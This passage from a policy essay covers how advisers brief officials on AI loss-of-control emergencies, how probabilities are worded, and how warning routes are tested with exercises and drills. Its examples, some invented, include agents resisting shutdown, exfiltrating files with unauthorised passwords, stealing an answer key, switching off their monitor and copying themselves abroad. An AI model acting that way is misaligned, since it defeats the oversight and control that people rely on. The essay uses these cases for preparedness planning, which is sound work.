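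The essay's guess is that the July break-in got more attention because it made a good story and because the AI companies themselves stressed its importance. The essay also notes that the OpenAI case was more serious than Anthropic's later ones, since the model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. Still, advisers can draw on the authority of people with direct knowledge of an incident. An official may take it more seriously if the engineer who investigated it is in the room.

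A vivid story can distort the facts. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) describes a "gang" of agents that broke into an online library to steal an answer key, but METR found that most of the agents didn't need one. The word "gang" also suggests a criminal motive. An official who repeats this version and is later corrected will be slower to trust the next briefing.

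Live demonstrations have helped explain other unfamiliar dangers. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used computer commands to open and close a large diesel generator's circuit breakers at the wrong moments, until the machine shook and poured out smoke. A video of the test made it much easier to explain that a cyber attack could wreck machinery.

An adviser could demonstrate loss of control by giving an AI agent a task and then telling it to shut down. A single run would be misleading whether or not the agent complied. If a model resists 2% of the time, one run will probably show it obeying, while 100 runs have an 87% chance of including at least one case of resistance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The adviser should therefore show the official every run, including those in which the agent shuts down as told, and let the official change the instructions. Even then, the runs show only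 that the model can resist shutdown in a setting built for the purpose. Runaway acceleration in AI research would be harder to demonstrate, because the official would see only work getting done faster.

### Choosing an analogy

Officials will compare loss of control to something they already know, whether or not the adviser suggests a comparison. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised decision makers to write down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before relying on that case.

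| Comparison | What it explains | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who abuses valid access | The danger can start inside the company, with real passwords | An employee has familiar motives and can't run as thousands of copies |
| The Morris worm of 1988, which spread much faster than its author intended | Software can do wide damage without an enemy | The worm could not plan or adapt to its defenders |
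| An epidemic | Small delays make containment much harder | A virus can't read the responders' messages |
| A reactor accident | Operators can lose control of a useful machine | Engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail |
| Robots in a film | Very little | The official may dismiss the danger along with the robots |

Comparing the AI to a disloyal employee is probably the best starting point for a security official, who will already know to cut off the employee's access, preserve the records and find out what they took. The adviser has to add that questioning the model may not help, because its account of its own actions may be false.

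### What does "likely" mean?

People can interpret the same probability phrase very differently. In 1951, a CIA estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who led the agency's work on national estimates, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He told this story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, which proposed attaching fixed numerical ranges to such phrases.

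US intelligence agencies now have a scale that assigns probabilities to words. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. But readers may not interpret the words this way. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested people in 24 countries on the similar scale used in international climate reports. Readers generally took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced this gap.

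Where the numbers appear also matters. Wintle and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements containing probability words from the American intelligence scale. With no numbers, readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time. When the numerical range followed the word in brackets, they matched 66% of the time. A table that readers had to click to open made little difference.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested an objection analysts sometimes raise, that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. However, quantification made people more overconfident when they produced the estimates themselves. So an adviser should give a number, explain where it came from, and ask someone else to estimate it independently.

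In an AI emergency, even a correctly used probability term can mislead. The earlier calculation gave the engineer's report an 8% chance of being real after one check. The official term for 8% is "very unlikely", and a busy official might stop reading there. But 8% is eight times the threshold for calling a duty officer. The adviser should state the probability together with the threshold at which the proposed step becomes worthwhile.

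### A one-page briefing

The example below continues the engineer's case, and all its details are invented. It is 10:40 on Tuesday, and a White House official with no technical background has to decide by 11:10.

| | |
|---|---|
| **What happened** | Overnight, AI agents at a frontier developer used an administrator's password that nobody had given them. They sent a large set of files to a cloud account outside the company. |
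| **Why it matters** | If the files are model weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model, and we can't recall the copy. If the agents acted on their own, they may do it again. |
| **Known** | The cloud supplier's own records confirm the transfer, which ended at 04:00. The supplier has frozen the account until 14:00. |
| **Not known** | What the files contain, who opened the account, and whether the agents still have the password. |
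| **Explanations** | A bad backup or other harmless fault: about 92%. A real emergency: about 8%, or 1 in 12. In that case, either a person directed the agents or they acted without instructions. We can't yet tell which. |
| **Next evidence** | The developer is checking which files left, using storage records that the agents could not alter. We expect an answer at 13:00. |
| **When options close** | At 14:00 for the outside copy, when the freeze ends. The agents could use the password again at any time. |
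| **Decision needed by 11:10** | Whether to ask the developer to stop this project's agents and save its logs, and whether to have the FBI seek an order extending the freeze. The company can restart the agents later. It would lose about a day's work on one project. |
| **Too early** | Shutting down the data centre. At 8%, the likely cost exceeds the benefit. |
| **Second adviser** | The company has sent backups to this supplier before, and agents often find passwords in shared files. Extend the freeze, but wait until 13:00 before stopping the agents. |

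The page doesn't use the term "loss of control", because the official can make this decision without it. If the 13:00 result shows that model weights left the company, the next page will need to explain what the model can do and why its developer may have trouble containing it.

The second adviser disagrees, so the official has a real choice to make. Stopping the agents now loses a day's work, while waiting gives them more than two hours in which they might use the password again or alter other logs. The official can compare these outcomes without understanding how the agents work.

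### Who should give the briefing?

Wasil and colleagues noted that skill in machine learning doesn't fully overlap with skill in threat modelling, forecasting and preparedness planning, so a good engineer won't necessarily make a good adviser. An adviser needs enough technical depth to read an AI agent's log, find out what instructions the agent had and notice when a test was badly built. They also need to explain the result clearly to an official who may have only four minutes to listen.

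An adviser should have these things before any emergency:

- **Clearance:** the adviser must be able to see intelligence about a foreign theft as well as companies' confidential test results.
- **Standing access:** the national security adviser and the chief of staff should both take the adviser's calls directly, and a cleared deputy should cover nights and leave.
- **Independence from developers:** the adviser should hold no shares in an AI company and have no job waiting at one. Survey respondents worried that officials' lack of knowledge already lets companies shape policy.

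The adviser should also meet senior officials regularly in quiet periods. A first half-hour session could cover the chain of causes, one real incident and a sample briefing page. In the second, officials could agree on which small steps they would approve at a probability of 5% or 10%, so that they don't have to settle the principle during an emergency. Crisis exercises such as RAND's can give them more practice. New officials would need the same sessions within weeks of arriving.

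A second adviser should look for an innocent explanation. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assessments. But formal criticism can become a ritual, because everyone knows the critic has to disagree. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), people who held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. The government should choose someone who doubts that loss of control is likely, and give that person the same evidence as the first adviser at the same time.

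### When does a briefing become advocacy?

People who take a job explaining loss of control will tend to believe the danger is real, and may choose the incidents, numbers and comparisons that frighten officials most. In 1976, for example, after a new influenza strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the head of the Centers for Disease Control wrote a memo recommending vaccination for the whole country. The memo cited a "strong possibility" of a widespread outbreak but gave no probability, and the memory of the 1918 pandemic did much to persuade officials. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped the programme partly because some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness.

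Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg studied the affair for the government. One lesson Neustadt later drew with May was to ask advisers what new evidence would change their minds. In the one-page briefing, that evidence would come from the storage records. If they show an ordinary backup, the first adviser should say that the alarm was false and recommend restarting the agents.

Kent saw the same tension in intelligence work. Analysts need to be close enough to policymakers to know which decisions they face, but can lose their objectivity if they get too close. An adviser who only recites facts may leave an official with no idea what to do with them, so the briefing has to include options. The adviser can still explain the drawbacks of each option, include the dissenting view, and leave the choice to the official.

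The government can also check an adviser's record. If the adviser gives 50 separate reports an 8% chance of being real, about four should turn out to be real. If none does, the adviser was probably exaggerating, because accurate 8% estimates would produce that result only 1.5% of the time (0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015). At two such reports a week, this check would take about six months. It works much less well for the largest claims, such as a prediction of catastrophe by 2050, because nobody can score them in time to decide whether to keep the adviser. Officials will have to judge those claims by the quality of the argument.

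## How can the system be tested before it is needed?

Officials can find out whether a warning route works by sending test warnings through it before an emergency. Most published exercises begin after the crisis has become obvious and the right people have gathered. They show what senior officials would want to know, but not whether anyone would have told them in time.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

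The exercise closest to the subject is RAND's Robot Insurgency, published in October 2025. RAND ran four two-hour sessions with different players over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

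In the first turn, a huge cyber attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

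The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. When they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. When they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. When they blamed an AI agent, they wanted China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. A government would struggle to mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players in every run wanted a faster way to trace an attack to its source. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

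In the second turn, the players assumed that much of the country's critical infrastructure was already compromised, perhaps beyond easy repair. All four groups wanted to counterattack, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems and a channel to China that officials had set up beforehand. They had no list of the most vulnerable systems, no good way to shut down some machines without shutting down all of them, and no response plan. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network too.

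The exercise is useful for finding gaps, but four role-played runs can't show how a real committee would behave. Two thirds of the players were analysts.

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 33 | 50 |

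RAND's team also wrote the options that the players discussed, adjusted them between runs, and picked out the main themes afterwards. Some of the agreement between groups may therefore come from the options they were given. Four groups is also a small sample. If only half of all such groups would ask for a channel to China, all four would still do so about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06).

The main limitation of RAND's exercise as a test of warning is that it starts too late. By then 26 people are dead, the committee has already met, and an expert briefs it, so players never have to decide whether an odd log is worth a phone call. RAND could add an earlier turn that shows players, without explanation, the fragments of information agencies would have held a month before the attack, and then record whether anyone asks for a meeting.

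A simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) comes closer to this. According to IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, players had to assess ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI developer, and signs of foreign interference appeared later.

RAND has used the same two-turn format for other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their top needs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals exploit a government-backed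 AI model.

The US government has also rehearsed with industry. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers two exercises. In the first, on 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts practised sharing information about an attack on an AI-enabled system, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

AI companies run their own exercises, though partly for a different purpose. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the political backlash after a catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment. A company that already rehearses the aftermath of a catastrophe could also rehearse the period leading up to one and include a government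 hotline in that exercise.

### Planning without ranking the dangers

Each exercise tests one scenario, and a government that has prepared for rogue agents may be no better at handling a theft. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from defence planning that avoids relying on a single scenario. Planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, then work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, they might ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud machines tonight, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency cut the machines off.

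The method has four steps:

1. **Build a varied set of scenarios.** Mengesha and colleagues used four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class they chose three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations (2³), and looked for scenarios to fill them. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has already begun to improve itself.
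2. **List capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "a deployed model". The full list has 65.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first decide whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and seldom do harm. Another might pay only for those that would decide the outcome.

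The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each. Two capabilities, getting institutions moving and acting jointly with other countries, came near the top under almost every rule. Such coordination helps in nearly every scenario but rarely stops a crisis by itself, so the exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, getting institutions moving qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%.

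Loss-of-control scenarios were the hardest to improvise for. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could put together on the spot was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyber threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, and the chances were independent, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). This calculation is too pessimistic if a partial response still does some good, but it shows why testing one capability at a time can make the system seem more reliable than it is.

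Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as tentative, and rightly so, because few people produced them. The method also doesn't set triggers or measure what any government can do today.

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment reportedly leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, along with any that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. The short horizon keeps planners to risks they can assess, but it works badly when a threat takes longer to prepare for than it does to arrive. If specialists expect a threat in three years, it enters the assessment when two years remain, so a capability that takes three years to build will be a year late. Experts' estimates for AI also differ so widely that the same threat could fall on either side of the likelihood threshold.

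The British government also assesses its national response capabilities directly. The 2026 review covered all 23 of them, and critics formally challenged its findings for the first time. In November, Harding (2026) reported a much less favourable view in *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*.

AI is a recent addition to this work. The AI minister told Parliament in October that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are built to handle. A test of a plan for such incidents would need to simulate their speed.

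### Would the experts arrive in time?

Many of the missing capabilities depend on people the government doesn't employ. In November 2025, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published a plan for bringing them in during a crisis. The plan describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years and the kinds of expertise needed to respond to each.

| Crisis | Main expertise needed |
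|---|---|
| A public model pieces together classified facts from open sources | Model testing, safety research, computing and monitoring, data forensics |
| A military warning system raises false alerts and skips the required human check | The same four, plus defence against attacks on AI and interactions between AI systems |
| A foreign state has hidden a backdoor in an AI system that protects the power grid | The same six |
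| A US cyber-espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself abroad | Model testing, safety research, computing and monitoring, interactions between AI systems |
| Hackers steal and publish a model with strong biological design skills | Model testing, defence against attacks on AI |
| Attackers get round a model's safeguards and use it to make a new pathogen | Model testing, safety research, defence against attacks on AI, data forensics, risk governance |
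| An AI agent designs a toxic chemical and seeks people to put it in a reservoir | Model testing, safety research, interactions between AI systems |

Model testers appear in all seven rows and safety researchers in six, so a government with little money could start with those two groups. CAISI employed just over 20 people when LawAI wrote the plan, and not all of them were technical.

Wasil and colleagues allowed 48 hours for an emergency response, but even the faster routes into federal service usually take three to six months. One of these routes excludes employees of for-profit companies, where most of the experts work. Another bars appointees from doing work that regular staff already do. A Secret clearance typically takes several more months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Most people in the United States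 with doctoral-level AI skills were born abroad, and those who are not citizens can't get a clearance.

LawAI's main remedy is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists in advance, train them together and leave them in their ordinary jobs until it needed them. A new Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 people would cost roughly half a million dollars before pay and training, which seems good value.

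A developer in trouble will want its best people for itself, and those people may own shares in the company they would be investigating. The corps should therefore include people from several developers and some who work for none. Some members could start work without a security clearance, since a developer's logs are often confidential but not classified.

### A programme of small, frequent tests

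The published exercises use invited players who know they are playing. An office that answers a hotline also needs tests that its staff don't expect. The programme proposed below sets initial targets, which officials should revise after the first year.

Testers would send the hotline 40 invented reports a year at random hours, so only about ten would arrive during weekday office hours. Half would describe an emergency and half a false alarm, such as an ordinary backup that looks like a theft. The tests would add 2% to the workload of an office that receives 2,000 reports a year.

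| Measure | How to score it | First target |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes from the first report to the named White House official; record the slowest case as well as the median | 60 minutes |
| Planted emergencies caught | Share that staff send up the route with the main facts intact | 90% |
| Planted false alarms escalated | Share that staff send up the route | 5% |
| Contacts | Share of people on the list, or their deputies, who answer within 15 minutes | 95% |
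| Clearances and equipment | Share of people on the route who can open a secure test message | 100% |
| Later discoveries | Number of real incidents that come to light elsewhere and that the office never heard about | None; publish the number |

The first year's scores will be imprecise. If staff catch 18 of 20 planted emergencies, the score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A drop from 18 to 16 the following year would be weak evidence that detection had got worse. Other faults, such as a dead telephone number, can be found with a single test.

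Some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them. Planted reports could test hotline staff in the same way. They would also keep staff in practice, which matters because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In laboratory searches by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. But planted reports also make emergencies seem more common than they are, so the measured detection rate will probably be higher than the true one.

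### One drill, hour by hour

In this invented example, the testers run a larger drill on a Saturday evening. They use the route that includes a duty officer and a named White House official, and they apply its time limits. Nobody on the route knows about the drill except a controller at each end.

| Time | What the testers do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | Check that no real emergency is under way | The drill can start |
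| 20:10 | An actor calls the hotline as a contractor at a frontier developer. Agents in a training run have switched off their monitor and started jobs on other machines | The operator logs the call by 20:22 and tries the duty officer |
| 20:40 | Wait | The duty officer's number is out of service. The deputy should take over now but answers only at 20:55 |
| 21:00 | A second actor, posing as a hosting company, tells CISA about odd traffic from the same developer | CISA's staff file the report as routine, and nobody compares it with the first |
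| 21:20 | A third actor reports that a chatbot has become conscious, and sends a screenshot | The operator logs the report and correctly sends it no further |
| 21:35 | Note the time | The deputy reaches the Situation Room and the named official |
| 22:00 | Send a secure test message with more evidence | The AI specialist on call can't open it, because the specialist's clearance has lapsed |
| 22:15 | Telephone ten members of the reserve corps | Six answer within an hour, and four could start work by morning |
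| 22:30 | Reveal the drill | The official has just asked the agencies to meet; nobody has yet called the developer |
| 23:15 | Collect the logs | Staff write down what they believed at each point before they compare notes |

The warning took 85 minutes to reach the official, 25 more than the target. The deputy answered 15 minutes late and then spent ten minutes finding out what a training run was. A short briefing would fix the second delay. The failure to connect the reports was more serious, because together they suggested that agents might already be outside the developer's network, but the official heard only the first. The office could replace the dead number on Monday, move both teams to one shared log within a month, and then run a similar drill with a different story.

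Unannounced drills can do damage. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started one at a change of shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, "this is not a drill". An employee sent a real missile warning to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. An AI drill therefore needs a code word that stops it at once. The drill should never reach the public, a foreign government or a developer's running systems, and real calls must take priority over it.

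### What the scores can hide

People who practise a scenario learn its writers' assumptions as well as their own jobs. Players in Robot Insurgency learned to expect a loss of control to arrive as a cyber attack with visible victims, but a real one may not. The same problem has affected national planning. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a list of US emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register for years, and its plans didn't allow for a virus that spreads among people without symptoms.

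Varied scenarios reduce this problem but don't remove it, because somebody still has to choose which features to vary. Testers could have people who doubt that loss of control is likely design a third of the drills. They could also use old records instead of invented ones. For example, staff could receive what OpenAI's employees saw in late May 2026, with the names changed and no hint of what followed. Nobody invented those events to teach a lesson, though whoever selects the records still influences the drill.

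Staff who know they are being scored may also escalate every report. They would catch more planted emergencies, but their false-alarm score would get worse. An office that meets the first targets is 18 times more likely to escalate a real report than a false one. If it catches 98% of emergencies the next year by escalating 30% of false alarms, that ratio falls to about 3. At 2,000 reports a year, the White House would then receive about 12 warnings a week instead of two. Managers should therefore never reward the share of emergencies caught without also considering the share of false alarms escalated. They should score the office rather than individuals, who would each see too few tests to be judged fairly.

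Staff may also learn to recognise the tests and handle them more carefully than real reports. Testers can check for this by comparing how long staff spend on planted reports with how long they spend on similar real ones.

A year in which the office detects no real emergency is very little evidence of whether it works. If one serious emergency occurs per year on average, at random times, an office that catches 90% of them would still detect none in 41% of years (e^−0.9 ≈ 0.41), and an office that catches only 30% would detect none in 74% of years (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74). A year with no detections therefore slightly favors the conclusion that the office is bad. Planted reports distinguish the two offices much faster, because an office that catches 30% would almost never catch 18 out of 20.

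Planted reports can't show whether real callers know the hotline exists or trust it enough to use it. Whenever undisclosed incidents come to light, as in California's case against OpenAI, officials could get some evidence of this by checking how many had reached the hotline, and how soon. If only a few had, the office's year was quiet because it failed to detect incidents, even if its staff did well in the drills.
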